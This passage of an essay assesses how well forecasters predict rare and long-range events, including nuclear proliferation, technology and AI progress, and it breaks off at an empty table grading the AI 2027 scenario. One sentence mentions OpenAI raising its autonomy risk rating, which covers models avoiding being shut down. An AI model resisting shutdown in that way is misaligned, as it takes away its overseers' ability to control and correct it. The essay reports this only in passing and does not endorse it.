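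The events have to be independent or nearly so. Three hundred forecasts that a banking crisis will reach 300 towns may amount to one forecast about the crisis. If all the events depend on a single cause with a 1% chance, then 99% of the time none of them will happen, even if every estimate was right. Correlation can also make a poor forecaster look good. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone in 2023 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. She could pick a winner for the 2024 presidential election and answer everything else as if that result were certain. About half the time she would do extremely well, so she would be more likely to rank first than an honest, calibrated forecaster.

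So we can detect that a forecaster overestimates rare events if she forecasts enough of them. It is harder to find 300 that are comparable to an AI catastrophe. She could estimate the chances of particular dams failing, volcanoes erupting and governments falling to coups. If she gave all 300 events a 1% chance and none happened, we could reasonably suspect that her 1% for an AI catastrophe was too high as well. She could reply that she knows a lot about AI and nothing about dams. Rare events involving AI would be more relevant, but there are fewer of them, and many would share causes, such as a weakness in one widely used system.

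Nassim Taleb and others called superforecasting a masquerade because it ignores extreme events. In a 2022 reply, Tetlock and colleagues conceded that nobody had tested whether their methods of choosing and training forecasters work for such events. They expect the benefit of these methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but think neither side knows how quickly.

The scoring rule may encourage high forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the logarithmic score penalises underestimates of rare events far more than overestimates, so a forecaster with a range of estimates has a reason to choose one near the top. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. She expects the best score if she states the average, 0.37%, which is almost four times the middle value. That is also the right probability for a bet on a single event, so the score rewards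 the correct number, although Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what people mean by a belief. But the average depends heavily on the highest value she takes seriously, and for AI extinction there is little evidence about what that value should be.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used, is meant to avoid the long wait for outcomes. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two groups that can't communicate (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, *Reciprocal Scoring*, preprint, 2021). Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and her prize shrinks with the squared distance between her prediction and that median.

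Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on a lazy answer. In an example from the preprint, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three choose the same one of these numbers, none of them can gain by changing their answer. Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy outcomes by assuming that Anna always does the serious work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too.

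The assumption that serious work leads to one answer is doubtful for AI extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's specialists and superforecasters were still far apart after four months of argument. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded a forecaster for answering about 3% when predicting the specialists' median for AI extinction, and 0.38% when predicting the superforecasters' median.

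The main evidence for the method is an experiment from June 2021. Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about matters such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney, all of which resolved at the end of that month. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100 each. A second group could win the same prize by coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third had a lottery with no reward for accuracy. The 17 superforecasters also answered the questions. These are the median errors, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so more negative numbers are better:

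| Group | People | Error of central estimate | Error across the whole stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the central estimates, and slightly but significantly worse on the whole range. Both beat the lottery. People under the two systems spent similar time on the survey, with medians of 44 and 41 minutes. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people to look for the truth when it is reasonably easy to find. The organisers had given everyone a link to historical data for each question, so people who did the work had a common place to start.

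Narayanan and Kapoor say that reciprocal scoring matched ordinary methods on the effects of Covid-19 policies, but the comparison comes from this experiment, which had no policy questions. The policy forecasts come from a second study in August 2020. Two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 in 2020 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Nobody can score those estimates directly, because the policies never took effect in that form. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low positions of contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to the forecasters' rating of a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy.

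The forecasters also estimated deaths if policy didn't change, which can be compared with the actual deaths. Their median was 280,000 for 2020, when about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 had died by the end of September. Ordinary scoring might have produced the same underestimates, since the pandemic surprised many people. But ordinary scoring would eventually have penalised those underestimates, whereas under reciprocal scoring a forecaster who shared the common error could still collect her full prize.

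The preprint's mathematical model shows how this can happen. A forecaster gives weight α to being close to the truth and weight π to being close to the other forecasters, and π grows with the prize. Her best answer is the average of her own estimate and the forecast she expects from the others, weighted by α and π. If everyone's information is unbiased, she expects the others to match her own estimate, so she reports it honestly. But suppose she believes the risk is 1% and expects the others to say 5%. With α at 1 and π at 4, she should report 4.2%, and a bigger prize would push her closer to 5%. If she shares the others' bias without knowing it, she honestly reports the same error they do.

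Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. They also worry about private information, such as an article in an obscure language that would change the forecast. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that nobody does is only 0.5%. Because the target is the team's median, this helps if the finder can convince her team-mates, but it helps less with an argument that most of them have heard and rejected.

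In a survey after the policy study, 12 of the 19 people who replied said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) warns that skilled forecasters may also be better at colluding than the ordinary participants in the 2021 experiment. Better anonymity could prevent collusion, but shared mistakes are harder to guard against. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who support the method, acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

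### From short range to long range

Reciprocal scoring relies on a group whose judgment is worth predicting, and the group's members earned their reputations mainly on short-range questions. Their skill at such questions is well established. In the US intelligence tournaments, the Good Judgment Project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts who could see classified information. It is much less clear whether that skill carries over to long-range questions.

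Even if forecasting skill carried over completely, it would be less useful for rare events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers give rough figures in which a superforecaster who raises the alarm for half of the events that will happen also raises it for 16% of those that won't. If 30% of the events happen, 57% of her alarms are correct. If 1% happen, only 3% are correct and the rest are false. An ordinary forecaster who catches the same half would raise the alarm for 31% of the events that won't happen. If 1% of the events happen, fewer than 2% of his alarms are correct, so the superforecaster's alarms are still about twice as likely to be correct.

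The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined whether participants' accuracy on short-range questions was related to their long-range views. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Participants who had done well on these questions did not hold noticeably different views about the risks up to 2100 from participants who had done badly. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With at most 169 participants, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 or more to reach significance, so the data rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

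The institute compared people's short-range accuracy with their opinions about 2100, because nobody knows yet how accurate those opinions are. The result therefore isn't evidence that short-range skill fails to transfer to distant events. If the best short-range forecasters had mostly agreed that the risk was low, that would have been a reason to lean towards their view. They didn't agree, so their records can't settle the dispute over how high the risk is. The short-range scores may also have been a poor measure of skill. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued, and the typical participant failed to beat a rule that assumed no change.

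In a proper test, the same people would answer hundreds of questions on the same subjects at ranges of, say, one, five, ten and 25 years. Researchers would rank them by accuracy on the one-year questions and then check whether those at the top were also more accurate at each longer range. Everyone would have to answer the same questions, for the same reason that F and G should. Their accuracy would also have to be compared with that of a simple rule, because almost anyone can look skilled at forecasting something that hardly changes. Few long-range records come close to this, but the 25-year forecasts of borders and nuclear weapons from 1997 do.

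Testing forecasters on long-range questions that have already resolved saves time but gives misleading results. Paleka and colleagues found questions of this kind in tests of AI forecasters. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. By early 2024 that question could only have resolved as yes, because a no would take until 2036. A forecaster who always expects dramatic events to happen soon would score very well on such a set, while a cautious one would score badly even if she turned out to be right about most of the questions still open.

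Another approach is to choose short-range questions that bear on the long-range one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest asking for conditional forecasts: the probability of a catastrophe if the short-range event happens, and the probability if it doesn't. A question is informative if those two probabilities are far apart and forecasters broadly agree on each. Asking whether the Red Sox will win the World Series would be useless for forecasting an AI catastrophe, but asking whether AI systems will reach a high standard in software engineering might be quite informative. The method can identify events that forecasters think are connected to a catastrophe, but they could all be wrong about the connection.

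More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute will then be able to check whether the people who were accurate over the first two or three years were also accurate over eight. This would directly test whether accuracy carries over to longer periods, although eight years is still not long-range. The institute could also check whether the people who did best over eight years lean towards either side on the risks up to 2100.

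## What forecasts of ten years and more have achieved

People have made long-range forecasts for decades, and many of the forecast dates have now passed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed these old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts when choosing grants. Most of the arguments he had seen were anecdotal, with optimists listing a few old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing a few that failed badly. He looked instead for large collections of forecasts that somebody had checked, and mainly found that it is difficult to learn much from them.

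Some forecasts are worded too vaguely to judge. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't explain how accurate a forecast has to be to count as reliable, so a judge today could defend either verdict. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 can be checked against the actual figure of a little over 6.1 billion. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if data are missing. Another 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the two sources that researchers found had no figures for that exact year.

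Old forecasts also rarely include probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Many of the forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most famous exercises or their funders ever went back to check the results.

### Success rates from 14% to 76%

Researchers who scored old technology forecasts despite these problems found very different success rates. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied forecasts that gave a year for some technical event. They counted a forecast as a success if its error was no more than 30% of the time it looked ahead, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking further.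 The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them larger errors, such as six years in either direction for a 20-year forecast. Events came early about as often as late. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up from the same group, covering only ranges of ten years or more. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents on subjects such as population, energy and the economy, and could verify 435 of them. Forecasts of more than 20 years did no worse than forecasts of ten. This seems at odds with the earlier drop in accuracy, although the follow-up had no shorter forecasts for comparison. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, partly because Mullins treated every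 forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. On that reading, the population forecast from 1980 succeeds if the world reached 6.35 billion people at any time between 1994 and 2006, even though it was wrong about 2000.

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and the experts judged about 45% to have come true. The figure was about 80% for computers and communication and below about 50% for every other field. The best-rated forecasts included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright attributes the higher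 rate in computing and communication to rising capabilities and falling costs, two trends that were already under way in 1967 and continued.

Kahn and Wiener also indicated how confident they were, writing that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. They gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with probabilities that work out at between 17% and 83%. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) infers that they gave every item on the main list more than 83%. If they gave each one 90%, their Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. On computers and communication alone, it would have been about 0.17. Muehlhauser acknowledges that they may have meant something weaker, and they denied that the book was an attempt to predict the future.

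The highest success rate comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology was on sale, in use or fully tested anywhere in the world. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information did better, averaging 0.87 for sensing, command and cyber warfare, against 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

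The figure of 0.76 depends heavily on how Kott and Perconti compiled the list. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research goes well" became "will be available", which probably made the forecasters look worse. The list also includes opposite predictions. Two sources predicted that aircraft would carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while a third predicted no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, so one side was almost bound to be right. Kott and Perconti think a more serious limitation is that they didn't count the technologies that nobody had predicted. Such a weapon could defeat an army that had prepared for every correct forecast.

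These success rates are hard to judge without a baseline, the score that a simple method would have got on the same questions. A forecaster in 1995 who predicted only that existing prototypes would be on sale by 2020 might have been right 90% of the time, but it would have been much more impressive to predict ten technologies that nobody else believed in and be right about three. A poll of engineers at the time would have shown how obvious each forecast was, but nobody seems to have run one. Fye's group and Mullins did compare their forecasts with uninformed guesses, but Muehlhauser doesn't find their models of guessing convincing.

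Kott and Perconti mention a small study that comes closer to having a baseline. In 1981, researchers set out 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, but that is a low standard if some of the scenarios were far-fetched.

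### Bombs and borders over 25 years

The forecasts that Tetlock and his colleagues collected in 1988 and 1997 avoid most of these faults. The questions were precise and the forecasters answered in probabilities, so specialists can be compared with other people and with simple rules. In both years, the researchers asked how likely each of 21 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion as evidence, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The countries ranged from Pakistan and North Korea to Sweden and Brazil. In 1997 they also asked 40 questions about whether states would break up or their borders would move.

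Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues classed them as specialists or non-specialists by how they described their own work. The 1988 group included four proliferation specialists, and the 1997 group included 11, along with nine specialists on borders and secession. Three candidates later declared themselves nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including those about Sudan, Kosovo and Ukraine.

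The study uses two baselines. One is to answer 0% to everything. The other is to give every case the frequency with which changes really happened over that range. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so beating the second baseline is a real achievement. These are the Brier scores:

| Subject and range | Share that changed | Always 0% | Actual frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
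|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three ranges, the proliferation specialists' average error was 0.034, about 40% lower than the non-specialists' 0.057. The border specialists' average error was 0.097, slightly higher than the non-specialists' 0.092, but the difference was not statistically significant.

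The proliferation specialists did better than non-specialists mainly because they could tell the likely cases from the unlikely ones. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. They also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-specialists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan held their tests in 1998, and North Korea held its first in 2006. The border specialists, by contrast, gave lower probabilities than non-specialists to the changes that happened, at every range.

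Forecasts on both subjects were less accurate at longer ranges, and the error grew 2.5 times faster for borders than for proliferation. Between five and 25 years, the error of the actual-frequency baseline rose by about 0.08 on both subjects, so the difference isn't explained by border questions becoming harder more quickly. The border forecasters' error rose by 0.09, going from about a third below the baseline's to about an eighth below it. The proliferation specialists' error rose by only 0.03, and at 25 years it was still half the baseline's.

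Tetlock and colleagues also extended the trends beyond 25 years. On their curves, the border forecasters' advantage over always answering 50% disappears after a little over 50 years, while the proliferation specialists still have an advantage after 100. This extrapolation is speculative, and always answering 50% is easy to beat when most things don't change.

Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, perhaps because most disagreement at that range is random error. Most people also raised their estimates too little as the forecast period grew. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in the first five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it 41% over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or higher gave 25-year estimates below what this calculation implies, though the proliferation specialists came closest.

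### How strong the evidence is

These forecasts were a sideline to a larger project, because few people expected to find any skill at 25 years. The participants spent only about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding anything below 5% down to zero, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues think the rounding made little difference to the Brier scores, but it makes a forecaster who believed 3% indistinguishable from one who believed 0.01%.

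The proliferation result also depends on only three countries. Pakistan's declaration was the only change within five years of a forecast. The 11 specialists of 1997 had given it a probability of 58% on average, and the 23 other forecasters 38%. The study's main significance test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and range as separate observations, but six of those are for Pakistan, and a forecaster who was right about Pakistan over ten years was almost certain to be right over 25. The reported p-value, below 0.001, therefore overstates the certainty of the specialists' advantage.

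The specialists kept their advantage when Tetlock and colleagues left out easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil, which anyone who read a good newspaper could have ruled out, and counted only the three countries that did declare. They also kept it when the researchers added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya to those three. Their advantage therefore seems not to have come only from greater confidence about easy cases. Rescoring the forecasts as though Iran had acquired a bomb made the advantage slightly larger.

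On a related question in 1997, the proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 5% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. We can't tell from a single outcome whether they understood the risk better or were lucky, because people who think a catastrophe is unlikely will nearly always score better until one happens.

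Both meliorists and sceptics can explain these results. Meliorists can point to proliferation, while sceptics can point to borders and complain that the researchers chose subjects that change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues accept that complaint, and suggest that in future each side should state what it expects before the results come in. In their illustration, sceptics might predict no advantage for specialists beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and meliorists might predict an advantage of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The proliferation specialists' advantage was 0.40, four standard deviations from the sceptics' prediction. The border specialists had no advantage, as the sceptics would have predicted. Such predictions would be useful in a new study, but they can't settle much here, because Tetlock and colleagues chose the figures after seeing the results.

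### The claim about Tetlock's 2005 book

Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, contained almost no evidence about forecasts beyond about five years, though many people believe it showed that experts do no better than chance at that range and that long-range forecasting is therefore futile. Its "long-term" forecasts mostly looked three to five years ahead. Muehlhauser learned from Tetlock that only a few of the ten-year forecasts, and none of the 25-year ones, had come due in time for the book. Tetlock and colleagues now write that the book "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy".

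The book found that experts struggled to beat people from other fields, and that on subjects such as economic indicators and changes of leader they had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates. They were also less accurate the further ahead they forecast. But they did better than random guessing, contrary to the popular summary that they were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

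Tetlock is partly responsible for the misunderstanding. In *Superforecasting* (2015), which Open Philanthropy's review quotes, he and Dan Gardner wrote that experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out", and that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or the economy ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious and the occasional lucky hit. Accuracy can decline towards chance without reaching it, and when Muehlhauser looked up the scores, the decline was smaller than he had assumed. Muehlhauser also cites unpublished results from the Good Judgment Project, where superforecasters were on the right side of 50% about as often a year before a question closed as four months before. Those results are compatible with a slow decline over longer ranges, but a year is too short to infer much about forecasts of 25 years.

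### From slow variables to a new technology

The 25-year results are enough to show that people can forecast some things that far ahead. But proliferation is an unusually favourable subject. By 1997, specialists had half a century of cases to learn from, and the engineering was well understood. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might capture most of what the specialists knew. Does the country have an active weapons programme? Does it believe its survival is at stake? Could allies reassure it, or could sanctions or military strikes make it stop? The answers tend to change slowly, so a specialist who had them right in 1997 could still be roughly right many years later.

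Some aspects of a new technology also change slowly and for known reasons. The falling cost of computing was an example in 1967, and Kahn and Wiener did well when they relied on it. Forecasters can reasonably expect such a trend to continue for some time. Predicting what a technology will do to a society that has never had it is much harder, because nobody has seen enough cases to know which questions to ask. The researchers in the proliferation study could list the possible outcomes in advance. Apart from a terrorist or other sub-national group getting a bomb, each outcome was a country doing something that other countries had already done.

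The border results are a reason not to assume that specialists will have an advantage. There are far more historical examples of border changes than of countries acquiring nuclear weapons, yet the specialists did no better than anyone else. Tetlock and colleagues think this is most likely because the causes of secession and border disputes are less well understood than the requirements for building a bomb. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the scores. Someone deciding how much to trust specialists on a new technology needs to know in advance whether the subject is more like proliferation or borders.

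The proliferation specialists already scored better than the non-specialists at five years, while the border specialists did not, and both patterns held at 25 years. Two subjects are too few to establish a rule, but if AI follows the same pattern, short-range AI forecasts that have already come due could help show whether specialists' longer-range forecasts deserve extra weight.

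## How forecasts about AI have turned out so far

Researchers have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed without it. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions that gave a date, and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', or from predictions that had already failed. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a similar pattern called Platt's law, that forecasters always put AI about 30 years away. A date that far off is still soon enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster will probably have retired before it can be proved wrong.

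### What AI researchers expect

If Platt's law held, the expected date would move a year later every year. In surveys of AI researchers, it has moved earlier. The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical from round to round. All respondents have published at leading AI conferences. Some give the year by which they see a 50% chance that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others give the year by which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The group ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results. Alexander, as well as Sarma and colleagues, give the dates for occupations from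 the earlier surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18, which puts their arrival in 2042. The largest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released. But 2042 is not unusually early compared with older forecasts. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave a less demanding kind of AI a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050.

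The dates in the table's last column should never be later than those in the column before it, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. In the latest survey, the date is 56 years later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different people, so no individual contradicted herself. Still, two groups from the same field would hardly differ by half a century if its members had a settled view. Alexander points out that many respondents spend their careers on work such as image recognition or robot arms, and may never have thought about the question. The question about all occupations also came after questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded respondents of the jobs that are hardest to automate.

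Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing changes forecasts by 10 to 15 years even within a single definition. Respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its latest survey replied. The group thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

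Nobody can check the forecasts for human-level AI yet, but the researchers also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded these in 2023. The 2016 respondents had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and their median for the history essay, 2023, was exactly right. In 2022 a mostly new group of researchers gave dates for the same milestones. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of them, all earlier than the group's median dates.

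These nine surprises are less independent than they look. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and accounted for five of them, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Three others had already happened by the time of the survey. For example, the poker program Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers' median forecast in 2022 for an AI winning the World Series was 2027.

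Alexander suspects that the researchers always put moderately hard milestones five to ten years away, whatever the year, instead of having a particular date in mind. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for a milestone moved later by three years. It would not have moved if the researchers had kept to fixed dates, and would have moved by six years if they had always given the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck, because AI happened to become much better at language about five to ten years later.

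The researchers' forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. Their median forecast for when AI could prove theorems fit for a top journal was 2066 in the first survey and 2037 in the second. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), in December 2024 they did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Formal validation may take years, but Todd also cites hundreds of other open problems that OpenAI says its AI has solved.

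### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a fairer test than the surveys, because its participants had months to think and gave probabilities. Four of the questions that have resolved were about what AI systems could do. Three used benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that participants had given to the results that occurred:

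| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. However, all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to get all four wrong.

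The same participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect an optimism common among specialists more than insight. Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

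Combining people's forecasts helped more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

The institute now also runs a standing panel, LEAP, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of the answers with events up to October 2026. For the two benchmarks, he also gives his own forecast, which was higher than most people's.

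| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

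FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench Pro of competitive programming problems. All five forecasts were too low, but the timing of the check exaggerates the pattern. Four of the questions run to the end of 2026, so by October a forecast could have been proved too low but not too high. Todd's own median forecast for the AI companies' revenue at the end of the year was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high, but this can't be known yet. The two benchmark forecasts were so far below the results that they would still be too low at any later check. Todd also mentions that most people correctly forecast that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or GDP.

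### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the year ahead. The 421 people who answered were a very different group from the AI Impacts researchers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most of them claimed some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, came third. Epoch AI scored the results:

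| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
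| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

The benchmark forecasts are impressive, given how much the scores rose. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened and 24% a few weeks later, after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Judging by their written reasons, some Cybench forecasters ignored the existing trend, and others expected companies to keep quiet about a high score because it would alarm people.

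Extending the trend worked well for most of the benchmarks but badly for revenue, which was the largest miss relative to the size of the forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave the starting figure as $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even from the correct starting point, tripling gives $19.2 billion, far below the result, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

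Public concern was far lower than the median forecast, even though the companies' sales had grown so much. In 2024, about 0.4% of Americans had named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a round number such as 1% or 2% without much thought. A few forecast more than 5%, and some of them expected job losses to make AI a leading public worry within the year.

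Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy (such as avoiding being shut down) and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three ratings as having risen, which gives the medians a Brier score of 0.26, almost the same as answering 50% each time. On weapons, many forecasters had argued that AI would struggle to invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to people with only basic training, which few of them expected. These questions came closer to measuring harm than any others in the survey, but they measure a company's judgment about its models rather than any harm the models did.

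### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a different kind of forecast, a detailed month-by-month story of how AI might develop. The story stays close to conditions at the time of writing until late 2025. In the story's 2027, AI systems take over coding and then research, and superintelligence follows within the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the organisation behind the story, the AI Futures Project, checked it against events.

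| Prediction | In the scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
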